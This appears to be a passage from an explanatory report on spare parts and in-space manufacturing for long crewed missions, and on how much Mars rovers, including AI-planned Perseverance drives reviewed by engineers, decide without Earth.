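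Testing also gets slower as parts get better. Engineers improve a part by finding out how it fails and changing the design, but a more reliable part takes longer to fail. In the models that Owens and de Weck use, the MTBF grows in proportion to test time raised to a power, which has averaged about 0.34 in past programmes. With that exponent, doubling the MTBF takes nearly eight times as much testing, and a tenfold increase takes almost 900 times as much.

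Owens and de Weck also expect the cost to grow exponentially. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a general cost formula rather than records of what programmes spent. Other researchers found that the formula matched a 2009 study of electronics for a lunar habitat, but Owens and de Weck could not obtain that study.

For a whole Mars habitat, the calculation gave 10,089 kilograms of spares for random failures. Doubling the MTBF of every part cut this to about 76% of the original mass, and a tenfold improvement cut it to just under 45%. Making only the ten parts that contributed most to the mass ten times as reliable cut it to 80%. Halving every MTBF raised the mass by 35%, so parts that prove less reliable than expected add more mass than an equally large improvement saves.

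It may therefore be cheaper to make each spare lighter, or to repair individual components instead of replacing whole units. Astronauts on the ISS usually replace the whole unit, which saves them time but often means discarding components that still work. Making parts on site could also reduce the mass of spares a site must carry.

### What the space station keeps in stock

The ISS has a large stock of spare parts even though deliveries are frequent. Owens and de Weck, in *Systems Analysis of In-Space Manufacturing Applications for the International Space Station*, report an estimate for 2012 to 2020 of over 13,000 kilograms of spares in orbit and nearly 18,000 kilograms more on the ground, ready to launch if needed. Other researchers made the estimate from 2011 failure data. A few very large items account for much of the mass, and a Mars ship would not need all of them. But it could not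 get spares from Earth during the mission, so it would have to carry any it might need from launch.

The same researchers expected more than 95% of the spares for unplanned repairs to go unused, which is normal when spares must cover many unlikely failures. On the 1,100-day trip, a part with an MTBF of 100,000 days would still need one spare to meet the 0.999 target, and that spare would have a 99% chance of never being used. Planners cannot safely leave out the unused spares because they do not know beforehand which ones those will be.

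The formula also depends on failures being independent, and some failures on the station were not. Astronauts lose bone in weightlessness, which puts extra calcium into their urine. The calcium formed deposits that disabled the urine processor's distillation unit. A second unit of the same design would have been exposed to the same problem. Manufacturing errors caused several pump failures in the same processor. Engineers on the ground worked around such faults and later redesigned parts or sent new ones, but they could not send parts to a crew on the way to Mars.

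No crew has yet had to live off its spares for anything close to the 700 to 1,200 days of a Mars mission. Owens and colleagues found that, up to April 2022, the longest the ISS had gone between deliveries with people aboard was 116 days, though they note that it could perhaps have gone longer. *Modeling Logistics and Supportability for Crewed Missions Beyond Low Earth Orbit* (Vega, Kulikowski and colleagues, 2024) gave Tiangong's 182 days as the overall record in July 2024. A Mars mission would be roughly four to six and a half times as long. Tiangong's record may have been broken since, because crews there change over about every six months and a slightly longer gap between arrivals would be enough to beat it.

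### When the failure rate is uncertain

Engineers can't measure a failure rate directly, so they estimate it from tests, experience in use and comparisons with similar equipment. If the estimate is wrong, the number of spares will be wrong too. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the pump fails three times as often as expected. The average number of failures over 1,100 days rises only from 1.1 to about 1.3, but the number of spares needed rises from five to eight. Most of the extra stock covers the possibility that the pump fails at this higher rate.

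*International Space Station Operational Experience and its Impacts on Future Mission Supportability* (Owens and de Weck, 2018) compares NASA's original failure-rate estimates for 50 life-support units with its revised estimates as of February 2018. The estimates fell for 50% of the units and rose for 18%. They did not change for the other 32%, typically because those units had not failed and had not run long enough for engineers to learn much from them.

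The estimated failure rate rose most for a pump assembly in the urine processor, to nearly 7.8 times the original estimate. The assembly first failed after 12% of its expected MTBF. That alone was weak evidence against the original estimate, under which a failure that early had about a 15% chance. But the assembly failed nine times in just over nine years, each time sooner than its original MTBF.

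For a 1,200-day mission with a target of 0.995, the revisions lowered the estimated mass of life-support spares from 14,335 kilograms to 9,748. The system itself weighs about 1,377 kilograms, so even the smaller stock is about seven times as heavy as the equipment it supports.

The heavier stock was also more likely to run out. Planners using the original estimates would have expected a 1 in 200 chance of running out, but the chance was about 1 in 15 under the revised rates. They would have packed too many spares for the reliable units and too few for the unreliable ones, and a surplus of one part cannot make up for a shortage of another.

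The revised rates do not show how much of the improvement came from better knowledge, because engineers also redesigned some equipment during those years. A redesign can make a unit more reliable, but it also makes some earlier operating data less relevant. A new life-support system might therefore need more spares at first than an older one with the same true failure rate.

### Parts that nobody can fit

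Nobody would have been at Artemis Base Camp to fit spares during the 335 days between visits. Unless robots could fit them, the base would have had to rely on backups that were already connected and could take over automatically.

The pump needs one spare to meet the 0.999 target during the 30-day visit. During the empty period, it needs three connected backups, assuming they do not wear out while switched off. The formula gives the same result for three stored spares, but they would not keep the base running because nobody would be there to install them.

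Shutting down equipment can reduce the number of failures. Owens and colleagues expect that some life-support systems could be switched off between visits, but power and temperature control would have to keep running to preserve the habitat.

Vega and colleagues assume that equipment does not fail while it is off, but warn that it may not restart. If a base had 100 running parts like the pump, the crew would find, on average, more than 30 of them failed after 335 days. The crew might have enough spares but too little time to fit them, particularly if they needed some of the equipment as soon as they arrived.

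Crewed spacecraft have rarely been left empty for so long. Owens and colleagues counted only two cases of more than 335 days. The Chinese station Tiangong 1 was empty for 359 days in 2012 and 2013, and the ISS for about 350 days in 1999 and 2000, before its life-support system was complete. Beyond low Earth orbit, the longest such period had been about seven and a half hours, while the Apollo 17 astronauts were out on the lunar surface.

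### What NASA's 2026 Moon Base plan changed

NASA has since changed its plans, announcing on 24 March 2026 that it would aim for a crewed landing every six months after Artemis V, following a period with at least one landing a year. NASA's *Moon Base Architecture Users Guide* (2026) divides the programme into three phases and lists twice-yearly crewed missions and, later, a continuous crew presence. The agency hopes to have people on the Moon permanently by 2032, according to ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026).

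If crews still stayed for 30 days but came every six months, the base would be empty for about 150 days at a time instead of 335. The pump would then need two connected backups instead of three. If people were there all year, they could install spares as needed, and the number in stock would depend on the time between cargo deliveries, as it does on the ISS.

The planned deliveries are small at first. NASA expects 21 landings in the first phase to bring about 4,000 kilograms in total, less than a third of the spares that the ISS was estimated to keep in orbit. It expects 24 landings to bring about 60,000 kilograms in the second phase, and 28 to bring about 150,000 in the third. FOX 35 Orlando's *Life on the moon?* gives the same payload for the third phase but 26 landings. It dates the second phase from 2029 to 2032, which would mean a landing roughly every six to nine weeks.

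Not every landing will resupply the crew, because much of the payload will be new equipment and NASA envisions a base spread over hundreds of square miles. Landers also have to touch down some distance from existing equipment to avoid damaging it. A spare pump may therefore arrive on time but still be a long drive from the habitat where it is needed.

The new plan may also give NASA less practice for Mars. Owens and colleagues described plans to rehearse long Mars missions using the lunar surface, Gateway (a proposed station orbiting the Moon) and a Mars transit habitat. They thought such rehearsals would be most useful if the crews also went without deliveries. The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reports that NASA has paused Gateway indefinitely. More frequent flights would make a lunar base easier to maintain, but crews would learn less about managing for years without deliveries.

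## What can local manufacturing replace, and which decisions does it add?

Operators who can make parts on site do not need to predict which ones will break. They can store feedstock, the raw material for parts, and make a valve or a bracket after the old one fails. In space this has mostly meant 3D printing, in which a machine builds an object layer by layer from a digital file.

The drawback of making parts locally is that it adds decisions. For a finished spare, engineers on Earth have already chosen the design and material, tested the part and judged it fit for use. When a site makes the part itself, somebody has to do all of that after the failure, and may have nobody to ask.

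### Why one stock covers many failures

A spare pump is useful only if a pump fails, but a kilogram of metal wire can replace a kilogram of any failed parts that the printer can make from that metal. Planners who rely on such feedstock therefore need only one margin, in case the total number of failures is higher than expected, rather than a separate margin for each kind of part.

Suppose a ship has ten kinds of part that all weigh the same and fail as often as the pump in the previous section, once every 1,000 days on average. On an 1,100-day trip, the crew should expect about 11 failures. The ship must carry 64 finished spares for a 0.999 probability of having enough of every kind. If the crew could print all ten kinds from one material, feedstock for 23 parts would be enough.

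Feedstock also helps when engineers have misjudged failure rates, because metal that is not needed to replace a long-lasting part can be used for one that fails more often. The crew can change a part's design as well. Calcium deposits disabled the space station's urine processor, and any spare of the same design could have failed the same way, but a printer could in principle make a modified version.

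Raw material is easier to launch, too. Owens and de Weck cite a 2014 US National Research Council estimate that it could be packed 100 times as densely as ordinary cargo. Raw material also needs less foam to protect it from vibration.

### The modelled saving on a trip to Mars

In a 2016 analysis of in-space manufacturing, Owens and de Weck compared three ways to maintain the critical systems of a Mars habitat for 1,100 days. The first used only finished spares. The second added a machine that could make pipes, ducts, fans, heat exchangers, tanks and valves, together about a third of the item types on board. The third could also recycle failed parts into feedstock, up to ten times. Each had to keep the median risk of running out to 1 in 1,000, allowing for errors in the estimated failure rates.

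| Approach | Total mass of spares, feedstock and packaging | Saving | Mass covering the third that the machine can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished spares only | 17,232 kg | – | 5,318 kg |
| On-board manufacturing | 12,323 kg | 28% | 1,156 kg |
| Manufacturing and recycling | 11,254 kg | 35% | 125 kg |

The first total is higher than the 10,089 kilograms given earlier for random failures, partly because it includes scheduled replacements. For the items the machine could make, feedstock replaced finished spares weighing more than four times as much. The mass of the other spares also fell by about 750 kilograms, probably because the feedstock covered its share of failures with so little mass that slightly more risk was acceptable for the other items.

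Owens and de Weck assumed a hypothetical ability to make these items in space, and they left out the mass of the manufacturing and recycling equipment and its spares. They treated the mass saved as a budget for that equipment. The manufacturing budget of 4,909 kilograms looks generous, but recycling saves only another 1,069 kilograms, so a recycler that weighed more than this, including its spares, would make the ship heavier.

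The model also assumed that every printed item could be made from a single material, which Owens and de Weck call optimistic. A tank and a heat exchanger may need different metals, and each metal would need its own reserve, which would reduce the advantage over finished spares. If the printer broke down, a third of the item types would lose their source of spares at once.

They also tested how much manufacturing helps when the estimated failure rates are wrong. They packed for a 1 in 1,000 risk of running out of spares, treating the estimates as exact, and then varied the failure rates by as much as experience on the ISS suggested. With finished spares alone, the median risk rose to about 1 in 37. It was 1 in 60 if the ship could make a third of its item types and 1 in 119 if it could make half. Manufacturing helps, but even the lowest of these risks is more than eight times the target.

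### Whether a printer can make the parts that break

The ISS repair record is much less encouraging. In *Supportability for Beyond Low Earth Orbit Missions*, a 2011 NASA study, Cirillo, Goodliff and colleagues examined more than 1,500 unscheduled maintenance jobs on the station between 1998 and 2010 and concluded that "few if any" could have used on-board manufacturing. Many of the faults were in complicated units containing electronics, fluid systems or chemical processes.

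In many units, the casing and mountings make up most of the mass and are the easiest parts to print, but they hardly ever fail. The electronic cards, motors, switches and seals inside are much more likely to fail.

The 28% saving is in serious doubt because the model counts a fan as something the crew can make. A fan often stops because its motor or a bearing has worn out, and a new housing would not help. To achieve the saving, the crew would have to make the components that fail, or engineers would have to redesign the equipment so that the crew could make them.

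The estimate of "few if any" is also questionable because it predates the first printer in orbit and describes equipment mostly designed for astronauts to swap as whole units. The station's flight computers, by contrast, each contain several cards, and stocking cards instead of complete computers has saved considerable mass. Future equipment might similarly let a crew replace a printed part inside a pump.

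Cirillo and colleagues still recommend developing manufacturing for long missions, mainly as protection against unforeseen damage, such as a meteoroid strike on a critical component. They also suggest using it to make the special tools that many repairs require. A printer may therefore be worth carrying even if it hardly reduces the stock of spares.

### What people have made in space by 2026

The first printer on the ISS arrived in 2014 and printed in plastic. That December, NASA transmitted the design for a ratchet wrench, which the printer made in about four hours. Designing the wrench and passing safety review had taken most of a week. A second plastic printer, the commercially owned Additive Manufacturing Facility, followed in 2016. *ESA To Analyse First Metal Parts Manufactured In Space* (2026), an article by the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk, also mentions the Refabricator, a NASA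 machine from 2018 that was meant to turn plastic scrap into new feedstock. Most of the items in the Mars model would need metal.

Metal is harder to print because it has to be much hotter. The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a metal printer to the ISS in January 2024. The printer made a curved line that June and its first complete sample in the summer, according to ESA's *Metal made in space lands on Earth* (2025). It weighs about 180 kilograms and uses a laser to melt steel wire rather than metal powder, which would float around. Nitrogen replaces the air inside so that the hot metal does not oxidise.

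ESA's *Tiny thrusters 3D-printed in space* (2026) reports that a fifth sample, now back on Earth, includes the first thrusters made in space, two small ones designed by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). One was printed as close as possible to its final shape, and the other has thicker walls so that engineers can machine the inside more accurately. Engineers have not fired either one yet. All five samples are test pieces, so they demonstrate that the printer can make metal objects in orbit but not that it can keep a spacecraft running.

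China has tested metal printing without a crew. In January 2026, a printer aboard a suborbital rocket ran automatically during a few minutes of weightlessness, according to 3D Printing Industry's *China Successfully Completes Latest Metal 3D Printing Test in Microgravity*. *China Becomes Latest Space Power to Demonstrate Metal 3D Printing in Orbit* reports that another printer flew on the Qingzhou cargo spacecraft, where people on Earth started and stopped it several times. However, this trade article also calls the latest test suborbital and may have confused the two tests. The Polish company Orbital Matter has printed a 30-centimetre boom in open space, according to ESA's *First structure 3D-printed in the extremes of open space*.

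All of this used material from Earth. The clearest use of local material so far was by MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover that made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. Oxygen is a consumable, however, and as of October 2026 no mission had reported making a usable part on the Moon or Mars from the local soil.

Manufacturing methods for the Moon and Mars have been tested elsewhere. 3D Printing Industry's *ESA’s Orbital Metal Printer Produces Its Fifth Sample* (2026) reports that the company Redwire and NASA printed with simulated lunar dust on the ISS. Listek's *University of Arkansas Researchers Test Metal 3D Printing in a Mars-Like Atmosphere* (2026) describes a test on Earth. China's Chang'e 8 mission, expected later this decade, is supposed to try building with real lunar soil on the Moon.

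### Closure, and the parts that still come from Earth

Closure is the share of a site's equipment, usually by mass, that it can make locally. A site with 90% closure imports one tonne for every ten tonnes of equipment it adds or replaces. This figure can overstate the site's independence, because the imported tenth may include parts for every machine.

Electronics are usually the main example of parts that are hard to make locally. A computer chip weighs a few grams, but making one takes extremely pure silicon, a nearly dust-free factory and hundreds of processing steps. Bearings are simpler, but their balls have to be hard and almost perfectly round, and the machines that grind them need precise bearings of their own. Printed metal generally has to be machined and polished before it is accurate enough for bearings.

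Even simple circuits are difficult to make. Researchers at Auburn University and NASA printed silver and copper lines on an aircraft that flew 50 arcs, each giving about 25 seconds of weightlessness. 3D Printing Industry's *Auburn University and NASA Demonstrate Inkless Electronics Printing in Microgravity* reports that the silver lines had about half the electrical resistivity of those printed on the ground at the same settings (13.8 versus 26.5 microohm-centimetres), while the copper lines had nearly four times as much (160.8 versus 41.3). The laser had overheated the copper, and turning it down by 1% during the flight did not solve the problem. These lines are only the wiring of a circuit, which is far simpler than a chip.

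The best-known design for high closure came from a 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. Its participants designed a lunar factory that would copy itself using sunlight and lunar soil. A 100-tonne "seed" would land first and produce another 100 tonnes of equipment within a year. They estimated closure at 90 to 96%. The rest, which they called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and include microelectronics and ball bearings.

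At that level of closure, the first copy needs 4 to 10 tonnes of imports. But if every factory then copied itself each year, their equipment would total 51,200 tonnes after nine years, and the tenth year's copies would need at least 2,048 tonnes from Earth. That is more than 13 times the payload NASA plans for the entire third phase of its Moon Base. Doubling could continue for long only with almost complete closure or a very large supply line. The estimate came from a paper design, and nobody has built such a factory, even on Earth.

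*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposed starting much smaller, with machines that could not fully copy themselves. People on Earth would operate them remotely, and each generation would make a more capable one until the industry reached full closure and ran autonomously. In the paper's model, landing as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years would produce 156 tonnes of equipment, including 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes and manufacturing faster could produce as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots.

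About three and a half times the launch mass gives more than 250 times the equipment. These results depend heavily on the assumed speed of manufacturing, which nobody has measured on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues describe their modelling as simple and say it needs further analysis. The model also relies on the Moon being close enough for people on Earth to operate the machines, so a similar industry on Mars would need autonomy or a local crew from the start.

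### One broken part, from diagnosis to installation

A small repair shows which decisions move to the site. Suppose a cooling pump fails on a ship orbiting Mars, and the crew has already used its last spare. The pump's impeller, the spinning wheel that pushes the coolant, has cracked, but the crew does not know this yet. Software has switched off the electronics that the pump cools, and the ship can manage without them for ten days.

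The table shows a reasonable way to divide the decisions. Reaching experts takes minutes when the link is good, hours when the link is slow enough to delay the data, and about two weeks if the Sun has just blocked it.

| Step | Minutes away | Hours away | Weeks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Engineers on Earth, who can ask for more readings | Engineers on Earth, with the crew choosing much of what to measure | Crew |
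| Choice of design | Engineers on Earth, who can send a new file | Engineers on Earth | Crew, using files on board |
| Use of feedstock | Mission managers on Earth | Mission managers on Earth | Crew |
| Printing | Earth approves the start; software controls each layer | Earth approves the start; software or crew stops a bad print | Crew approves the start; software or crew stops a bad print |
| Inspection | Crew takes the scans; Earth interprets them | Crew takes the scans and sends the most useful; Earth interprets them | Crew |
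| Acceptance | Engineers on Earth | Engineers on Earth | Crew |
| Installation | Crew, with Earth checking important steps | Crew, with Earth checking before restart | Crew |

Replacing a single part takes more diagnosis than installing a spare pump, because the crew has to find out which part failed, and preferably why, rather than only that the pump has failed. If a loose screw in the coolant broke the impeller, a new impeller will probably break too. Cirillo and colleagues point out that engineers often did not know the specific fault in an ISS unit until it had returned to Earth for detailed analysis. A crew at Mars cannot send the pump back, so experts would have to work from photographs, measurements and whatever the crew found when they opened it.

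Next, someone has to choose a design. The original impeller may be made of a steel that the printer cannot handle, or have blades too thin to print well. Engineers on Earth could thicken the blades, simulate the pump to check that it would still work, and send a new file. When the link is down, the crew must either use a design it already has or alter one itself, without the specialists who would normally check the change.

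Printing parts requires deciding how to use limited feedstock, a decision that finished spares don't require because nobody can turn a spare pump into a valve. If the crew has two kilograms of wire left and the impeller takes half a kilogram, printing it may leave too little for a valve that fails next year. The flexibility that saves mass in the Owens and de Weck model therefore also requires someone to decide which future failure matters most. Mission managers on Earth are better placed to do this because they can compare failure rates across the whole ship, and they can set a feedstock reserve before contact is lost.

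During printing, some decisions have to be made too quickly for controllers on Earth to make them if the printer is beyond the Moon. The pool of molten metal is only a few millimetres across and solidifies almost at once, so the printer has to control it on its own. People can still decide whether to start and whether to carry on after a fault. A control centre in France supervises ESA's printer, which is easy because the printer is in Earth orbit. With a 20-minute delay, the printer would have buried a bad layer under many others before a controller saw it.

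The finished impeller may look perfect and still be weak. A three-dimensional scan can check its shape but will not find small holes inside the metal. ESA (2025) examined the first metal sample from the ISS with a microscope and a CT scanner, then compared it with an identical object that the same printer had made before launch. Engineers cut the sample into pieces, machined off the rough outer layer, and pulled or bent the pieces to measure their strength, sometimes until they snapped. The sample landed in February 2025, and they were still working on it that November.

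A crew cannot break its only impeller to test it, but it could use extra feedstock to print a small bar in the same run and break that instead. Breaking the bar would show whether the metal was generally sound but could miss a flaw at the root of a blade. Making many impellers on Earth with the same type of printer and testing them before the mission would give better evidence, but only for designs that someone thought of in advance.

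After a part is inspected, someone must decide whether the measurements are good enough to accept it. An impeller with a few small holes might run for a month or lose a blade on the first day, and fragments in the coolant could damage the backup pump. Owens and de Weck suggest using a lower-quality part as a temporary fix, such as a plastic one that keeps an ISS system running until a proper spare arrives. At Mars, a temporary part might have to last two years. Engineers on Earth know more about the metal, but the crew will suffer the consequences of the decision and has to make it alone during a conjunction.

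The last step is to open the pump, fit the impeller, refill the coolant and restart. Repairs inside a unit take more time and skill than swapping the unit. In ISS trials, astronauts were only partly successful at soldering, in part because they had less experience than professional technicians. Advice by radio could help a crew choose the right procedure, but would not improve their manual skill.

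### Robots that can do the fitting

If the ship or base has no crew, a robot has to carry the part to the pump and install it. NASA is testing robots for some of this work at its Johnson Space Center in Houston. Carroll's *NASA Equips Astronauts, Industry with Robotic Intelligence* (2026) describes a robotic arm running software from the company PickNik. The arm recognised a spacecraft hatch, turned the latch, grasped the handle and opened the door, then moved cargo bags between the hatch and a storage bin.

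This would solve part of the problem of getting spares into an empty lunar base. Fitting an impeller is harder, because the robot would have to undo fasteners, handle seals and notice if something did not sit properly. NASA's *Reliable Robots* describes a closer example, in which a NASA intern developed software so that a standard commercial arm and camera could inspect and maintain a freezer like those on the ISS.

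Both tests took place on the ground, and NASA says the facility is for developing robots that work under human supervision. Supervisors on Earth could watch a robot open a hatch on the Moon and stop it within seconds. At Mars, the robot would have to detect a jammed latch itself, or at least stop pulling until someone replied.

Better habitat design can make robotic repair easier. At the Houston facility, lunar habitat designers can find out what robots struggle with. Changes such as a bigger handle or better lighting may help astronauts as well. A pump with a simple cover and large bolts might help robotic repair more than a smarter robot would. But the robot would also need spares, and many of them would be motors, bearings and electronics that the site could not make.

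### Whether local manufacturing reduces dependence

Local manufacturing reduces dependence on cargo if the equipment works. The repair steps suggest that it also requires more judgement, because more people have to understand how parts fail, which materials suit them and what flaws are tolerable. A small crew will not include a specialist in each of these. As closure increases, the people running a site have to understand more processes, so a lunar factory with 96% closure would import little by mass but might need advice on almost everything it did.

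Most of that judgement can be provided remotely. A part for Mars may take more than two years to arrive, while a design can get there in minutes. For a fault that can wait a few days, local manufacturing replaces a very long wait for delivery with a short communication delay. The crew then depends much less on deliveries, though it may rely on people on Earth as much as before.

The advantage is much smaller when the link is down. If the pump fails at the start of a two-week conjunction, the crew can immediately install a spare impeller that engineers tested on Earth, but using a printed one requires a series of decisions that the crew must make without consulting those engineers. The crew could print an impeller before the conjunction and have experts on Earth approve it from scans while the link was still open, but the metal would then no longer be available for a valve. It may therefore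 make sense to carry finished spares for equipment that must keep working through a conjunction, and to rely on feedstock for equipment that can stay broken until contact resumes.

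## How much do spacecraft and their crews decide without Earth today?

Rovers on Mars decide more for themselves than astronauts do. A rover can drive for three days before anyone reviews its progress, while controllers in Houston follow the space station's crew through many procedures step by step. Astronauts near Earth get an answer within seconds, so NASA has had little reason to make them manage without one. Rovers have worked alone on Mars for years, but the evidence about isolated crews comes mostly from simulations.

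### Landing without help

Perseverance's seven-minute descent to Mars in February 2021 ended about four minutes before controllers saw it begin. During the descent, an onboard computer calculated the spacecraft's position by matching photographs of the terrain with a map made from orbit, then selected a landing spot within reach. This process is called terrain-relative navigation. Engineers had marked dangerous ground on the map beforehand, so the computer chose among places that people had already judged safe.

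Future landers may not have such a good map. Amini and colleagues list proposed missions to Mercury and Saturn's moon Enceladus among those that would need onboard hazard avoidance, partly because little is known about the surface. A lander there would have to judge whether the ground is safe as well as work out its own position.

### How Perseverance drives

People on Earth give the rover a destination and a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav software finds the way. It builds a height map of the ground ahead from camera images, compares several possible paths and follows one. (Deep Impact's comet-navigation software was also called AutoNav, but it was a different program.)

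Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* that Perseverance has used its autonomous navigation software, AutoNav, to "execute or evaluate" 90% of the distance driven. "Evaluate" presumably includes stretches where the software only checked a path that people had drawn, so the share it chose itself may be lower. Still, AutoNav has become the rover's main way of driving, partly because Perseverance is the first NASA Mars rover that can steer itself at close to its top mechanical speed.

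Perseverance's longest drive in one sol, or Martian day, was 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover Driving Record*. That is an average of about 94 metres an hour. The longest one-sol drive by an earlier rover was Opportunity's 219 metres in 2005.

The distance covered without human review is a better measure of autonomy. Perseverance's record is 699.9 metres over three sols, and Nash and colleagues say that no autonomous drive plan has run for longer without review. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* notes that the rover set this record on the fairly flat floor of Jezero Crater. AutoNav later took it through a field of boulders at Snowdrift Peak.

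### Finding its own position

Perseverance couldn't drive further alone mainly because it gradually lost track of its position. It estimates its movement by following features from one camera image to the next, and small errors add up. On a long drive the estimate can be wrong by up to 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). With an error that large, the rover can't safely pass close to a known hazard, so it may stop early and wait for instructions.

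Until 2026, only people could correct this error. The rover sent a panorama to Earth, where mapping specialists matched it with images from orbit and sent back its position with the next drive plan. This could take a day or more.

A new program called Mars Global Localization does the matching on board. Perseverance takes five overlapping pairs of images around itself, and the program turns them into a view from above. It then slides this view across an orbital image and a height map to find the best fit. The rover first used the result in regular operations on 2 February 2026 and did so again on 16 February.

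Nash and colleagues tested the method on 264 panoramas from earlier stops and reported an accuracy of 0.36 metres, with 99% of the results within 0.93 metres of the position human specialists had found. JPL gives the accuracy as about 0.25 metres, but that is the size of one pixel on the orbital map and roughly the most common error, so 0.36 metres is probably the fairer figure. Both are much better than 35 metres.

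The program runs on a commercial phone processor that Perseverance originally carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The chip is more than 100 times faster than the rover's main computers but has no protection against radiation. In a simulation of a harsh orbit around Earth, radiation corrupted about 4,300 bits of its memory a day. The rover therefore calculates its position twice, restarting the chip in between. The main computer accepts the answer only if the two results match and the correction is not too large.

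During testing on Mars, the two results differed by a millimetre. The error was far too small to affect a drive, but the main computer rejected the position. Engineers traced the problem to about 25 damaged bits and found a way to keep the program from using them.

JPL says the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances without calling home", but this is true only as far as position errors are concerned. The rover still needs power, a map of the area and a route, and people decide where it goes. As of 16 February 2026, the 699.9-metre record still stood.

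### Choosing which rocks to examine

Scientists can't choose a rock for a rover to study until they have seen pictures of where it has stopped, and waiting for the pictures can delay the work by a day. A program called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover choose a target as soon as it arrives. Scientists specify the kind of rock they want, and the program searches the rover's images for one and aims a laser instrument at it.

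The best figures come from the older Curiosity rover, which uses software called AEGIS to choose targets for its laser. Amini and colleagues report that AEGIS hit the preferred type of outcrop over 93% of the time, compared with 24% when the team aimed without seeing the ground. Perseverance carries a version of the same software. This decision is easy to delegate because a bad choice wastes only a few laser shots. People on Earth choose which rock samples Perseverance collects, because it has a limited number of tubes to put them in.

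| Decision on Perseverance | Who makes it | Limits set by people |
|---|---|---|
| Landing spot | Onboard computer | Map with dangerous ground marked |
| Destination and waypoints | People on Earth | – |
| Path between waypoints | AutoNav | Route and destination |
| Position after a drive | People until 2026; now the rover can do it | Two matching results and a maximum correction |
| Some laser targets | AEGIS | Type of rock |
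| Rocks to sample | People on Earth | – |

A rover could take on more of this list. Amini and colleagues cite a study in which engineers gave a test rover on Earth the aims of a campaign instead of a sequence of activities. The rover needed 80% fewer sols to finish and surveyed 267% more locations per week. Engineers can rescue a stuck test rover on Earth the same afternoon, but a Mars mission would probably have to be more cautious and accept a smaller gain.

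### The drives that a generative AI planned

In December 2025, Claude, a generative AI system made by Anthropic, planned two of the Perseverance rover's drives. Claude ran on Earth and did work that the mission's human route planners normally do. The rover received waypoints as it would have from them.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of rover driving, along with images from orbit. JPL says Claude also had data on the slope of the ground. Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, built a route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised it. Finally, it wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.

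Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, for example, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

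People still approved every waypoint in the AI's route before it left Earth, so JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" can only describe the first draft. The rover gained no new authority. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows it choosing one path over others during the second drive, as it does when people set the waypoints.

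Anthropic, which makes Claude, says the engineers expect it to halve the time they need to plan a route, which could let the team fit in more drives. This estimate was made after two drives, and neither organisation has given measured planning times. The saving will also depend on how long people spend checking the routes. Moving such a planner onto the rover would be a much bigger step, because the rover could start driving before anyone had seen the route.

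### Three rovers that share out the work

NASA's CADRE project (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) would delegate a different kind of decision. It consists of three solar-powered lunar rovers, each about the size of a carry-on suitcase, and a base station on their lander. People on Earth would give the team a goal, such as exploring a particular area. The rovers would then choose a leader to divide the work among them, and each would plan its own part.

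Some of the work needs more than one rover. When the rovers drive in formation, one can send radar pulses into the ground while the others pick up the echoes, which should give a better picture of what lies below. They also have to coordinate among themselves when to take the regular breaks they need to cool down during the lunar day. If one runs low on power, the team may have to change its plan.

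The rovers have most of this autonomy because three of them working together would keep many operators busy, not because the response-time rule requires it at the Moon. JPL built the rovers, and NASA assigned them to the third lander from the company Intuitive Machines, which is due to land in the Reiner Gamma region. NASA's 2025 schedule put the flight in the second half of 2026, with about two weeks of work on the surface. The rovers have so far divided work among themselves only in tests on Earth.

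### Why missions leave proven autonomy unused

Later missions may not copy the three rovers even if they succeed. In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe far from Earth. The program received goals instead of detailed commands, made its own plans and diagnosed faults that engineers had simulated, such as a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. A timing error in the software stalled it partway through, but the experiment met its objectives after engineers restarted it with a shorter plan. Amini and colleagues cite it as a technology demonstration that did not lead to routine use on science missions.

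In 2020, they gave three reasons why this keeps happening. One is that autonomy affects the entire spacecraft. Engineers can test a new camera in a laboratory and attach it to an otherwise familiar design, but software that replans the spacecraft's activities changes how they design, test and operate almost everything else. NASA's usual scale for judging whether a technology is ready also works badly for such software.

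Caution also limits how much autonomy NASA's spacecraft have. The agency has flown successful missions for decades without much autonomy, and teams competing for funding tend to propose software that has flown before because it looks less risky. A 1980 NASA study group led by the astronomer Carl Sagan had already called the agency's use of computer science "conservative and unimaginative". Finally, Amini and colleagues say that NASA's science, technology and human exploration divisions have little incentive to plan together, so each develops its own pieces of autonomy technology.

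They have an interest in this argument, since most of them worked at JPL and were asking NASA to invest in their field. Their case on cost is also weak. They calculate that operating 20% more efficiently would have saved $480 million of the $2.4 billion that NASA's science division had spent on mission operations in ten years, but the 20% is illustrative, not measured. The Sagan group had predicted that autonomous mission control could cut operating costs to 1% of their 1975 level by 2000, but costs did not fall that far.

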